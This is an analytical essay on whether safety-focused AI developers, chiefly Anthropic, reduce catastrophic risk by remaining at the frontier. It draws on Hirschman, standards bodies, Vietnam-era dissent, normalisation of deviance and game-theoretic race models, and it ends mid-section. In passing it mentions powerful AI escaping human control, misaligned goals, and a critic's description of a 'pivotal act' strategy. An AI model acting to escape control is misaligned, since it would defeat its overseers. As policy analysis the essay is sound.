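# When staying at the table pays off for safety-focused AI developers

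## What does staying at the table mean for a safety-focused AI developer?

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. People in the field call both the systems and the companies the frontier. Some of these companies warn that the technology could cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse it or because the systems come to pursue harmful goals of their own. A safety-focused developer is a company that builds frontier AI and names reducing AI's dangers as a main reason it exists. Its defenders hold that it can do more good as one of the field's leaders than from outside. Its critics reply that it speeds up the development of technology it considers dangerous, and that it gives up the standards of conduct it set out to defend so that it can keep its position.

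Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is the clearest case. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) warned that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well, and that competitive races might lead companies or nations to deploy systems that nobody should trust. The company gave three reasons for building such systems itself: some of the worst problems might arise only in models near human ability, some safety methods work only on large models, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on them will produce convincing evidence of it.

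In the same statement, Anthropic admitted that this research could hasten the deployment of dangerous technology and described some precautions. It generally did not publish work meant to make models more capable. It trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but put safety research ahead of a public release, which came once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. The tension remained as the company grew. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. Amodei still thought halting AI development was infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, but now wanted the whole frontier to slow down.

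Whether safety is "a main reason for existing" is judged by what a company says about its purpose, and such claims are easy to make. Anthropic has at least made its purpose part of its legal structure. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the interests of shareholders. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) drew attention to its incorporation papers, which Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state of Delaware. In 2021 the purpose was to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement"; later versions changed this to humanity's long-term benefit. Neither wording mentions catastrophe, so any commitment to preventing it rests mostly on the word "responsibly". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that the directors' duty could lead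 some investors to discount the stock. But directors have wide discretion in how they balance these interests, and the label "safety-focused" describes a company's declared aim rather than its conduct. Google and Microsoft also employ safety researchers, but they fall outside the definition because neither company exists for that purpose.

### Where the table is

Staying at the table means remaining a participant whose choices others must take into account, and accepting the sacrifices that requires. No single body sets the rules for AI, so what a developer may do depends on several overlapping arrangements.

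One table is industry practice, which includes the tests companies run before a release, the risks they disclose, and the safeguards that customers and recruits have come to expect. Another is legislation. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had so far focused on transparency laws, export controls on chips, and collecting data on AI's effects on work, and that these were not enough. By November the proposals also included mandatory testing and auditing, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with access like an employee's. Government contracts are a third, because a supplier and an agency must agree on what the agency may do with a model.

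Staying at the table also includes joining other companies in agreements with governments. Seven leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the US government in July 2023, and the administration announced a second round that September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes the second round as an interim step while the administration worked on regulation. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a centre in the Commerce Department evaluate early versions of their models before public release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

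Some of these seats don't require building frontier AI. A university or a charity, for example, can give evidence on a bill. But only companies with unreleased models worth testing can join an agreement to hand them over, and a company's example has little influence on the industry unless rivals compete with it for staff and customers. So the case for building frontier AI to gain influence has to rest on the kinds of influence that a frontier company has and an informed outsider lacks.

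### Exit, voice and three moves

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert O. Hirschman argued that people dissatisfied with a group have two basic choices. They can leave (exit) or stay and try to persuade the others to change (voice). Exit ends the leaver's complicity and may improve the group by signalling that something is wrong. Voice is often more difficult and stressful than exit.

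The two affect each other. *Taking Voice Seriously*, written some fifty years after the book, argues that leaders respond to discontent when members can leave easily and when they cannot leave at all. People who cannot leave have reason to organise, and leaders learn from their complaints where they have gone too far. Leaders are less responsive, it argues, when leaving is possible but difficult. An AI developer with large investments and thousands of staff seems to be in much the same position, though the article is about public goods, not technology companies.

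Hirschman's distinction between voice and exit needs refining here, because a participant can argue against a proposal and lose. It can then accept the result, stay but decline to go along with it, or leave.

A *concession* is the acceptance of something one had opposed, in order to remain a participant. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains the internet's basic protocols, and *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), a guide to its decision-making, distinguishes several things that people call compromise. Engineers who give up some processor speed to save power are weighing one good against another. A minority that still thinks a proposal is deeply flawed, but has no energy left to fight it, has capitulated. Two factions that each drop a serious objection so that both their proposals can pass are horse-trading, which leaves two unanswered problems instead of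 one. Capitulation and horse-trading are concessions when the aim is to keep one's place. Someone who has been persuaded has not made a concession. Outsiders often cannot tell the persuaded from the worn down, since both stop objecting, so a record of what each party said beforehand helps.

*Refusal* means remaining a participant while declining the disputed demand. A browser maker might keep its seat on a standards committee but never build a feature the committee approved, and an AI company might keep selling to a government but rule out one use. Refusal lasts only as long as the other participants tolerate it, and they may expel the refuser. *Exit* means leaving the company, the market or the standards body, or setting up a rival one. A researcher's resignation from an AI company in protest counts as exit by the researcher but not by the company.

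Leaving the frontier differs from the exit Hirschman had in mind, in which customers leave a shop and the lost revenue pushes it to improve. A developer that stops building frontier models takes nothing from its rivals and probably sends them its customers, which eases the commercial pressure on them. Its departure can still serve as a signal or move talent to some other effort.

### What would count as paying off

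Whether staying has paid off depends on *counterfactual influence*, the difference an actor's presence makes compared with what would have happened without it. Growth in revenue or market share may help staying pay off, but does not show that it has. Amodei accepts this standard, writing that Anthropic's strategy was meant to leave the world in less danger from AI than it would face without the company.

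Let *R*₁ be the probability of an AI catastrophe with the developer at the frontier, and *R*₀ the probability had it stayed away. Staying pays off if *R*₁ is smaller than *R*₀. Better conduct by the developer, its rivals or governments lowers *R*₁. The developer raises *R*₁ if it speeds up the race or weakens norms in order to stay in it.

Nobody can observe *R*₀, and most of the disagreement is about what belongs in it. If a legislature passes a safety law that a developer supported, the developer deserves credit only for provisions that would otherwise be missing, or for how much earlier the law passed because of its support. Likewise, if rivals would have reached the same capabilities on the same date anyway, the developer has not sped up progress. Defenders of staying are tempted to assume that rivals would have built the dangerous models anyway but would never have adopted the safeguards,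 and critics are tempted to assume the opposite on both points. Either side could be right, but the claim about models and the claim about safeguards need separate evidence.

The answer also depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Anthropic considered three possibilities in a 2023 statement. If safety is easy, catastrophic failures are unlikely whatever the company does, and its presence matters little. If safety is hard but achievable, the company expected to contribute most, by finding safe methods and spreading them. If safety is close to impossible, the company's role would be to provide evidence of the danger and warn others, so that they could stop the development of dangerous systems. Anthropic said it should act as though this last case might be true until it had good evidence otherwise. In that case, speeding up AI development does the most harm, and the benefit of staying depends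 on whether people believe warnings from a company that sells AI.

A *norm* is a shared expectation about conduct whose breach others notice and hold against the breaker. Harm to a norm is different from harm to the reputation of whoever breaks it. A developer might promise to let outsiders test each model before release, then release one untested. If newspapers and competitors condemn it and the competitors keep testing, its reputation has suffered but the norm still holds, because others are enforcing it. If the competitors use the release as an excuse to drop their own tests, and people eventually stop complaining, the norm is gone. The developer's reputation might even recover, since people no longer expect anything better. The evidence of damage to a norm is therefore mostly in what others do afterwards. A company with a good reputation can also do more damage by conceding than one with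 a bad reputation, because others take its acceptance as a sign that the practice has become respectable.

### Why standards bodies make a usable test

The AI companies' record is short, and many of its outcomes are still undecided. Older disputes over technology offer a comparison. Several of the best documented took place in standards bodies, where companies and others agree on technical specifications so that one maker's products work with another's. According to the AI Standards Hub, these bodies follow a broadly similar process. Someone proposes a standard and shows a need for it, a working group of experts drafts it, and the draft is then reviewed for approval. The bodies differ more in who can be a member and what counts as agreement.

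The members of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, are organisations, and any organisation may join. Working groups write the drafts. Under its rules (W3C, 2023), a group has consensus when a substantial number of participants support a decision and nobody sustains an objection. If someone does, the chair may still record the decision and move on once the group has duly considered the objection. Voting is a last resort to break a deadlock, with one vote per organisation. Any dissenter, member or not, can lodge a Formal Objection, which requires a formal response. If the staff cannot settle it within 90 days, they must start forming a council, drawn largely from two elected boards, to uphold or overrule it. A member can also resign from a group by written notice. Revised rules (W3C, 2025) dropped one late approval stage and added an earlier phase meant to prevent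 objections to new groups.

The Internet Engineering Task Force has participants but no formal members, and it does not vote. Its credo is "rough consensus and running code". Resnick explains that a chair may declare rough consensus over a continuing objection if the group has considered the objection and judged the trade-off worth making. A large majority is not enough if it dismisses the objection without considering it.

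The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national standards bodies, which make decisions by vote. A proposal needs a simple majority of the participating members of the relevant committee, and at least five of them must actively support it and nominate experts. To pass the later ballots, it needs two-thirds of those participating members in favour, and votes against can make up no more than a quarter of all votes cast, including those from countries that took no part in the drafting.

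| Body | Who takes part | How it decides | What a dissenter can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| W3C | Member organisations, invited experts, staff | Consensus; votes only to break deadlock | Lodge a Formal Objection, or resign |
| IETF | Anyone who participates | Rough consensus, as judged by the chair | Appeal the chair's decision |
| ISO | National standards bodies | Ballots with fixed thresholds | Vote against, with technical reasons |

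Approval does not make anyone use a standard. The rules of the W3C (2017) required working groups to show experience of implementation, meaning that someone had built the thing and it worked with other products. Ian Hickson, who edited HTML, the language of web pages, made a similar point in *Chipset support is a good argument* (2009). Another participant had complained that browser makers could veto parts of HTML. Hickson answered that nobody had given them the veto, but that a specification they do not implement "is fiction". Hickson added that, in practice, a browser needed roughly one per cent of users before its maker could affect the direction of the web. Two days later Hickson (2009) wrote that specification authors had "zero power" to enforce compliance. A colleague, Julian Reschke, objected that this made it sound as if implementers never build anything they dislike. As an example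 of the danger, Hickson cited XHTML2, a proposed successor to HTML that browser makers ignored, and accused its writers of forgetting the people who would have to implement it.

The standards fights resemble AI most closely in this dependence. A browser maker had influence over the web because it had users, and it might lose them by refusing to support a popular feature. Similarly, an AI company has influence over industry practice because people want its model. In both settings, a principled participant can argue that it must give way on one point to keep the users who give it influence on the others.

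These disputes also left unusually good evidence. The W3C must archive its minutes and decisions and publish any Formal Objection to a decision about a public document, so historians can often see what the dissenters predicted and check it against events. The record has gaps, since some mailing lists are open only to members and the council deliberates in private. But the outcomes are known, such as whether browsers adopted copy protection and whether a rival format spread or died out. The fight over encryption export controls ran mainly through government regulation rather than a standards committee, but historians can compare its outcome with the forecasts too.

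The comparison with standards bodies has limits. A standards body debates a draft and then decides on it, whereas AI companies, legislators and agencies bargain in many places at once, with nobody presiding over the whole process. Engineers can also often repair the harm from a bad web standard, and a dissenter who gave way too early could contest the next version. A developer that misjudges a concession on catastrophic risk may not get a second chance, so even if conceding had worked well in standards fights, that record would apply only partly to AI.

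## How could staying help, and how could it do harm?

A developer at the frontier might reduce the danger from AI in four ways. Rivals may copy its safety practices, lawmakers may take its advice, its researchers can study the strongest models, and it may build a lead that it can later use to proceed more cautiously. Each of these benefits has a corresponding harm, often made possible by the same quality that gives the developer influence.

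### Setting an example

Anthropic's "race to the top" theory is that a company can show a responsible practice is possible, and something like market pressure will then push its rivals to adopt it. Rivals can also use the safety techniques the company publishes, and if it publishes detailed analyses of the risks, the public can oversee the industry better. The theory's name suggests a plan to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI, but Amodei rejects that reading in the November 2026 essay.

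Amodei's most concrete example is hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and many came because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

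AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, so a rival that loses several of them over the same issue has a reason to act. But Amodei doesn't name any of the practices or say how far interested rivals went in adopting them, and he has an obvious motive to think the effect is strong. The effect should also be stronger for some practices than for others. Candidates can see whether a company publishes a safety report, and rivals can easily start publishing one, but it's harder for candidates to tell whether the tests behind it were any good. A rival is also unlikely to hold back a profitable model for months to please a few recruits.

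Even so, some of Anthropic's critics accept part of the theory. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous critique on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Shaya Zarkesh, who quit Anthropic in 2026 after almost two years, was no longer confident that its existence made the world better, but *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) credits the company with important precedents for safety and transparency.

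In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reprints Amodei's October 2026 reply to criticism from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. In it, Amodei says that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier. In a footnote to the November essay, he adds that they still work to some extent for a company that isn't the leader, but less powerfully. If both statements are right, a developer gets most of its influence from being among the leaders and only some more from being first. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, so the step from second place to first may be the hardest to justify. Calvin had complained about Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". According to Mowshowitz, Amodei agreed that the company could have handled that better.

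A respected participant can also do harm by making the whole activity look acceptable. If the people best known for worrying about catastrophe are building the technology, others may conclude that building it can't be so bad. Zarkesh joined Anthropic largely out of belief in its founding premise, began by training models to operate computers, and rose to lead a team that built research infrastructure. If Zarkesh would otherwise have gone to another frontier company, little changed. But if the alternative was to stay out of the field, Anthropic's reputation for safety added a capable worker to the race. In Amodei's account, recruits carry good practices to rivals, but those recruits may also be people whom only a safety-focused developer could have drawn into the field.

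*The MisAnthropic Statement*, issued in light of Anthropic's public offering of shares, accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". Its signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart, as well as Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's rival xAI. People who want AI stopped and people who want it accelerated can both resent a company that sells itself as the responsible one. The list is evidence that this resentment is broad, but it is little evidence of whether the branding has made the race more respectable.

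### Advising the people who write the law

Politicians rarely know much about how AI systems work and depend on people who do. A company that builds the systems can tell them what the next models may be capable of, and when it asks for rules that would cost it money, politicians have some reason to believe it. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, an outsider's account of Anthropic's thinking, begins its summary of the company's strategy with staying on the frontier to have "a seat at the table" when governments bargain over AI. CA23 makes a similar point in Anthropic's favour, that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

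An anecdote from Anthropic's early years shows how much some of its leaders believed this. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls a lunch at the company's office while he was deciding whether to take a job there. He remarked that the government would do nothing about AI until it was far too late. A co-founder told him he was wrong, saying that serious people in Washington were watching closely and adding, "They trust me." Vendrov thinks this was when he decided to join. He is writing from memory about events between October 2022 and May 2023, and gives only the gist of what people said. His story is evidence that the promise of political influence helped Anthropic hire, but it doesn't establish whether anyone in Washington trusted the co-founder.

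The trouble with such advice is that the adviser has a commercial stake in the law. In October 2026 somebody leaked a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had circulated. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said policymakers had asked the company to put ideas it had promoted for months into legislative language, and that it had shared the draft with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that Cimino had addressed details and missed the central problem. The draft would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz did not think it clearly better than passing nothing. Calvin objected that some of its wording seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous deployments, while federal officials would have had to meet an enormously high bar to block one.

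A company that sells across the country has an ordinary business reason to prefer one national rule to many state ones, and it may also sincerely think the national rule would be safer. Outsiders can't separate the two motives, and perhaps the company can't either. Ben Thompson, a technology and business writer, sees the same mixture in the call for pacing. In *Frontier Overhangs* (2026), he accepts that the call may be sincere but says it would also be strategically useful, because it would give the leading labs time to work off the backlogs that rapid advances in their models have caused.

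Anthropic is not unusual in this. OpenAI recently published data on how well its successive base models predict text, a measure of progress that frontier companies normally keep private. Zarkesh calls this a "true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate, and because companies could use a measure they all disclosed as the basis for slowing down together. But Zarkesh adds that OpenAI may expect a limit based on this measure to help it compete, and that the measure only roughly indicates how much harm a model can do. Lawmakers will therefore hear self-interested advice from every company that has its own models. They can learn more from a company's support for rules that would hurt it more than its rivals.

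### Studying the strongest models

Anthropic argues for building large models because some safety research is impossible without them. This argument assumes that such models are coming anyway. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic said it might prefer a transition spread over centuries but had to prepare for the outcomes it expected. It also acknowledged that working on AI might have biased its expectations. If large models are coming anyway, researchers who have the strongest ones can find new dangers early, test remedies and publish them. This route needs less goodwill from rivals than the others do, since a company can use a published safety method without caring about the reasons behind it.

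Safety research needs access to the models, which isn't quite the same as building them. Embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic has begun to admit, could do some of the same work inside another company. But they depend on that company to let them in, and they can't decide what it trains next. The research argument for staying is therefore strongest for experiments that require control over how a large model is trained, and weaker for testing a model that already exists.

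This route can do harm by speeding up progress for everyone. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and eventually came to believe that pushing towards self-improving AI was desirable. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race by advancing the frontier, by adding to the competitive pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI, and by helping China through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

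Calvin's list of complaints includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team designing the company's own chips, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the statement that Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. That is a reasonable defence against a charge of hypocrisy, but computing power bought in the ordinary course of business accelerates AI as much as any other. It is harder to say whether a rival would have bought and used it just as quickly.

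How much acceleration matters depends on how likely powerful AI is to escape human control. A commenter on *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, whom others call Ryan, guesses that the Anthropic leaders who think actively about that risk consider it about five times smaller than he does, and the risk from totalitarian regimes about twice as bad. He suggests that many of the company's alignment researchers are closer to his view. Someone who thinks loss of control unlikely would see little harm in a year's acceleration but possibly great harm in letting an authoritarian state build powerful AI first. CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed, agrees that it might be the best one available if the risk of misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) were negligible.

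### Spending a lead

A company several months ahead of its rivals can, in principle, pause for that long without losing first place, and use the time to study its most capable model and fix problems before going further. According to CA23, Anthropic's behaviour suggests that its real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it believes it can control, pause and "burn its lead" on alignment research, then let AI rapidly improve AI and gamble on a pivotal act. A pivotal act is a single drastic step meant to end the danger from AI permanently.

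CA23 makes six points in defence of the strategy before attacking it. Two are the benefits to policy and to rivals' practices. It also argues that lasting safety is very hard to achieve, and that the strategy is one of very few plans anyone has laid out in full. The fifth point is that Anthropic's models behave better than OpenAI's in everyday ways. The sixth is that, since people today are not especially moral, a company with good values might have a case for gathering power. This last point is uncomfortable because it would justify almost any concession that kept the company ahead, provided one trusted its values.

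CA23's first objection is that a developer won't have much of a lead to use, probably less than a month. Ryan was more pessimistic in the earlier discussion, where his median estimate was that Anthropic would be three months behind. He also guessed, with very low confidence, that a well-run year of delay might cut the risk from about 40 per cent with a token effort at safety to 20 per cent. If the benefit were proportional to time, a one-month lead would reduce the risk by less than two percentage points (20 ÷ 12 ≈ 1.7), though the first month might well be worth more than the average one. On these numbers, the lead is a modest benefit compared with the years of racing needed to gain it.

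A company can also give up its lead gradually, without stopping. Ryan would count it as a year's delay if half of the computing power and researchers went to well-chosen safety work for two years. Zarkesh reports that Anthropic has delayed its next large training run and moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and calls these meaningful sacrifices. Amodei says that the company has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. So the company does sometimes give up some of its lead, but it's unclear whether it would do so if it risked losing its place.

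Employees' finances could also affect their judgement on that occasion. Another commenter on *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* points out that Anthropic's employees, including those who assess its models' dangers, hold a lot of its stock, and that a pause of months or years could kill the company. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to guard against this when he joined. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he committed to managing his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the stock lose value, and he acknowledged that some risk to his judgement remained. A reader asked why he would take stock at all in a job that involved evaluating Claude's character.

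*My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, an early account, expresses confidence that if the plan no longer seemed good, the company's leaders would be able to switch to one that did not require keeping up with the top companies. They may have the legal power to switch, but the claim assumes that they would still recognise when to do so after years of arguing for keeping up.

### The effectiveness trap

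James Thomson worked on East Asia at the US State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, while the government took the country deeper into the Vietnam War. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) asked what had become of the officials who doubted the policy. Many, he wrote, had fallen into the "effectiveness" trap. An official's chief asset was a reputation for being effective, and open opposition would damage it, so doubters kept quiet or gave way on today's issue in order to have influence on a later one. They also reasoned that resigning would give up even their small chance of preventing a few bad things.

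Staying silent to preserve influence can be reasonable in each individual case. But the same reasoning applies the next time, and it applies more strongly when the issue is more important, because influence then seems more worth preserving. As a result, an official can go a whole career without using that influence.

Thomson also described how the government made dissent comfortable. When George Ball, an undersecretary of state, began to express doubts, he became the in-house devil's advocate, and his colleagues invited him to speak from time to time. This let Ball feel that he had fought for what was right and let his colleagues feel that they had heard the other side, while the escalation continued. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". The government also put its doubters to work on public relations, because they were good at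 soothing other doubters. One of Thomson's senior colleagues spent three quarters of his working days on it. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and argued unsuccessfully for a question mark after the title.

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman drew on Thomson's account to argue that an official dissenter becomes predictable, so colleagues can discount objections they already expect. By accepting the role, the dissenter also gives up their most powerful weapon, the threat to resign in protest. Hirschman saw a worse problem in organisations that can do great public harm. The more dangerous their course becomes, the more their loyal members feel they must stay to prevent the worst, so leaving gets harder just when the case for it gets stronger. But he also thought that when an organisation can harm people outside it, members don't escape the harm by leaving, and it may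 be useful for some doubters to stay, as long as they find their courage at the decisive moment. Thomson likewise admitted that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left sooner.

The comparison fits an AI company's safety staff better than its chief executive, because Amodei can decide to hold back a model, while Ball could only advise a president. But Anthropic is in something like Ball's position when it deals with governments and rivals, and its place at the frontier gives it influence, as an official's reputation does. Zarkesh was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be inside the company for any decision that risked falling behind.

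Zarkesh attributes this to the staff's good intentions. People who believe their company is more likely than its competitors to do good can come to see keeping it ahead as an altruistic duty, and compromising on a safety principle to do so as responsible. The more charitably Anthropic's staff think of OpenAI, the harder it is for them to justify their own speed on safety grounds, so they have an incentive to keep distrusting it. Zarkesh thinks the resulting hostility towards competitors and China has held back the cooperation that pacing requires. Thompson (2026) had made a related point in June, arguing in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively.

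None of this proves that the distrust is mistaken. People can have a selfish reason to believe something true, and a company that trusted its rivals too readily could also do harm. Zarkesh's letter is more useful as a warning that those who have built their lives around the idea that their work protects people are badly placed to judge whether it does. Zarkesh admits recognising the full extent of this bias only after leaving. Thomson saw the same bias in Washington, where each decision gave the people who made it a larger stake in having been right from the start.

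### When nobody decides to lower the standard

The officials in Thomson's account knew that they were keeping quiet, but standards can also slip without anyone noticing. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions the departure becomes normal. She developed the idea in a study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. For years engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals in the shuttle's boosters, and every flight that survived the damage made the next one easier to approve. The night before the launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer argued that freezing weather could make the seals fail, but managers overruled them. By then, managers expected anyone who wanted a delay to prove that the flight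 was unsafe.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI companies. They take four mechanisms from research on organisational failure, illustrate them with three disasters and look for each mechanism in AI.

| Mechanism | In an earlier disaster | At AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | *Challenger*: with the schedule slipping, people who urged caution had to prove the danger | Competition makes a safety test look like a delay |
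| False assurance from past success | *Challenger*: every safe return seemed to confirm that damaged seals were tolerable | A release without incident seems to confirm that the tests were good enough |
| Structural secrecy | Three Mile Island nuclear plant: operators handled faults informally, so warnings never reached those who could act | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release |
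| Loss of independent oversight | Boeing 737 MAX: Boeing's own staff did much of the regulator's certification work | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

On this account, people can cause harm without being wicked or even careless. The managers who approved the *Challenger* launch sincerely thought it was safe. For a company that relies on the character of its people as its defence, this explanation is more worrying than greed, because good character would not prevent this kind of mistake.

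Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. All three ended in disaster, so we can't use them to estimate how often this kind of drift leads to disaster. Many organisations probably relax a rule, learn that it was unnecessary and carry on safely. The evidence from AI is ambiguous in the same way, because a company that revises its safety policy may be drifting or learning. Barkett and colleagues suggest that revisions should follow new information about safety if the company is learning, and competitors' actions if it is drifting. They also acknowledge that AI companies are far more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were. They believe awareness is not enough while the structures stay the same, but concede that this is easier to assert than to verify.

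When a developer is weighing whether to stay, it is hard to count the concessions it has already made. It may carefully record the ones it knows about and miss the largest, because by the time anyone adds them up, nobody there remembers having objected to it.

### "If I don't, someone worse will"

Many defences of staying rely on the old excuse that somebody will do this anyway, so it had better be me. One weakness of this excuse is that it sets no fixed limit on harm, and so lets a company do more harm as its rivals do more. A commenter on *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* observes that if a company's existence is good as long as it does slightly less harm than its competitors, however much that is, then it can easily justify continuing to build bigger models.

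Philosophers have mostly used weapons work to test the excuse that someone worse would otherwise do the job. In a 1973 critique of utilitarianism, Bernard Williams imagined George, a newly qualified chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such work, but the colleague replies that the laboratory will exist regardless, and that if George refuses, the post will go to a man with no scruples who will pursue the research much more zealously. On consequences alone, George should accept, because his family would have an income and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams thought he would be right to refuse. He argued that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, and that a theory leaves George no integrity if it requires him to abandon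 his deepest convictions whenever another person's plans make that useful.

Williams thought that integrity can sometimes be outweighed. In another of his examples, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting one himself, and Williams thought that he probably should. Anyone who believes that AI could kill everyone will say that the stakes are more like Jim's than George's, only much larger. On that view, George's case is a weak argument against staying.

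The argument is better once we look at how George would help. He does good by filling the only vacancy and then working slowly. A frontier developer can do neither. It has to work about as fast as its rivals to remain at the frontier, and because the frontier has no fixed number of places, its arrival doesn't stop a worse company from building models too. An individual engineer who takes a job at an AI company may displace someone, as George would, but a company that enters the race usually adds to it, and so has to justify itself by the good it does with its influence.

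Jonathan Glover took up the excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. On their next visit, each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager can detect what any one bandit has done, yet the village goes just as hungry. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as a share of the total. A developer that brings dangerous AI forward by a few weeks can't treat its contribution as zero just because several companies are doing the same.

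The bean example doesn't settle cases in which another bandit would have taken exactly the same beans. In those cases, Glover looked at side effects, such as whether a refusal would encourage other people to refuse, and he had little patience with people who refuse only to keep their own hands clean. On his approach, the answer depends on evidence about what a refusal would do. A famous laboratory's refusal might change what other scientists think is decent, or its rivals might hire its staff and carry on.

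*On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by the physician Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin, discusses people who contribute to wrongs that others commit. One case is the refugee camps formed after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Some of the killers controlled the camps and took a share of the aid, so agencies that fed the refugees also fed the killers. Some agencies left and others stayed. Lepora and Goodin argue that complicity comes in degrees, depending on how bad the main wrong is, how much the contribution matters, how knowingly and freely the contributor acts, and whether the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. An agency could be complicit and still be right to stay, because the refugees would otherwise starve.

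This account describes staying more honestly than the excuse does, since it lets a developer say its choice was right without claiming to be blameless. But it offers no common scale for weighing the factors, so people who disagree about AI will continue to disagree. It also covers only part of what a frontier developer does. Anthropic may be complicit in its rivals' speed, but it builds its own models, so it is directly responsible for them rather than complicit.

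Company leaders say they can't stop the race to build AI but can take part more safely than their competitors. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for many years, is not sure whether this makes building the technology moral. But writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he is confident that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence takes on an even greater one, to do everything possible to "change the circumstances". "Everything possible" has no clear limit, and a company could never prove that it had done enough. Still, the demand shifts attention from how a developer compares with its rivals to what it does about the race itself.

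Anthropic has some evidence in its favor on that measure. Amodei has asked for laws that would slow his own company, and he wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. Soares thinks the company falls well short of what its leaders say they believe. He says that when Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in a September 2026 television interview whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject.

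## What do models of the race say about one developer's restraint?

A company that slows down on its own gives up some of its lead, and how much this improves safety depends on what its rivals do next. Economists and philosophers have studied this problem with game theory, starting with the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of precaution from 0 to 1. Precaution slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precaution finishes first. If the winner's precaution was 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of being safe and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

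Suppose two teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 1, neither knows its own or the other's, and each thinks the other's success would be as bad as a disaster. Both then choose a precaution level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the risk is 80%. If each of two teams thought the other's success would be only half as bad as a disaster, both would take full precautions.

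Suppose one of the two original teams commits itself to full precautions and the other knows it. Armstrong and colleagues don't work through this case, but the result follows from their assumptions. The rival can skip fewer precautions and still win, so it raises its own precaution to about 0.82, and the risk falls from 50% to about 12%. This favors restraint, but the teams choose only once, so the rival can't use the other's restraint to build a lead. Later models let companies watch each other and change speed, and in most of them restraint achieves less.

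### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

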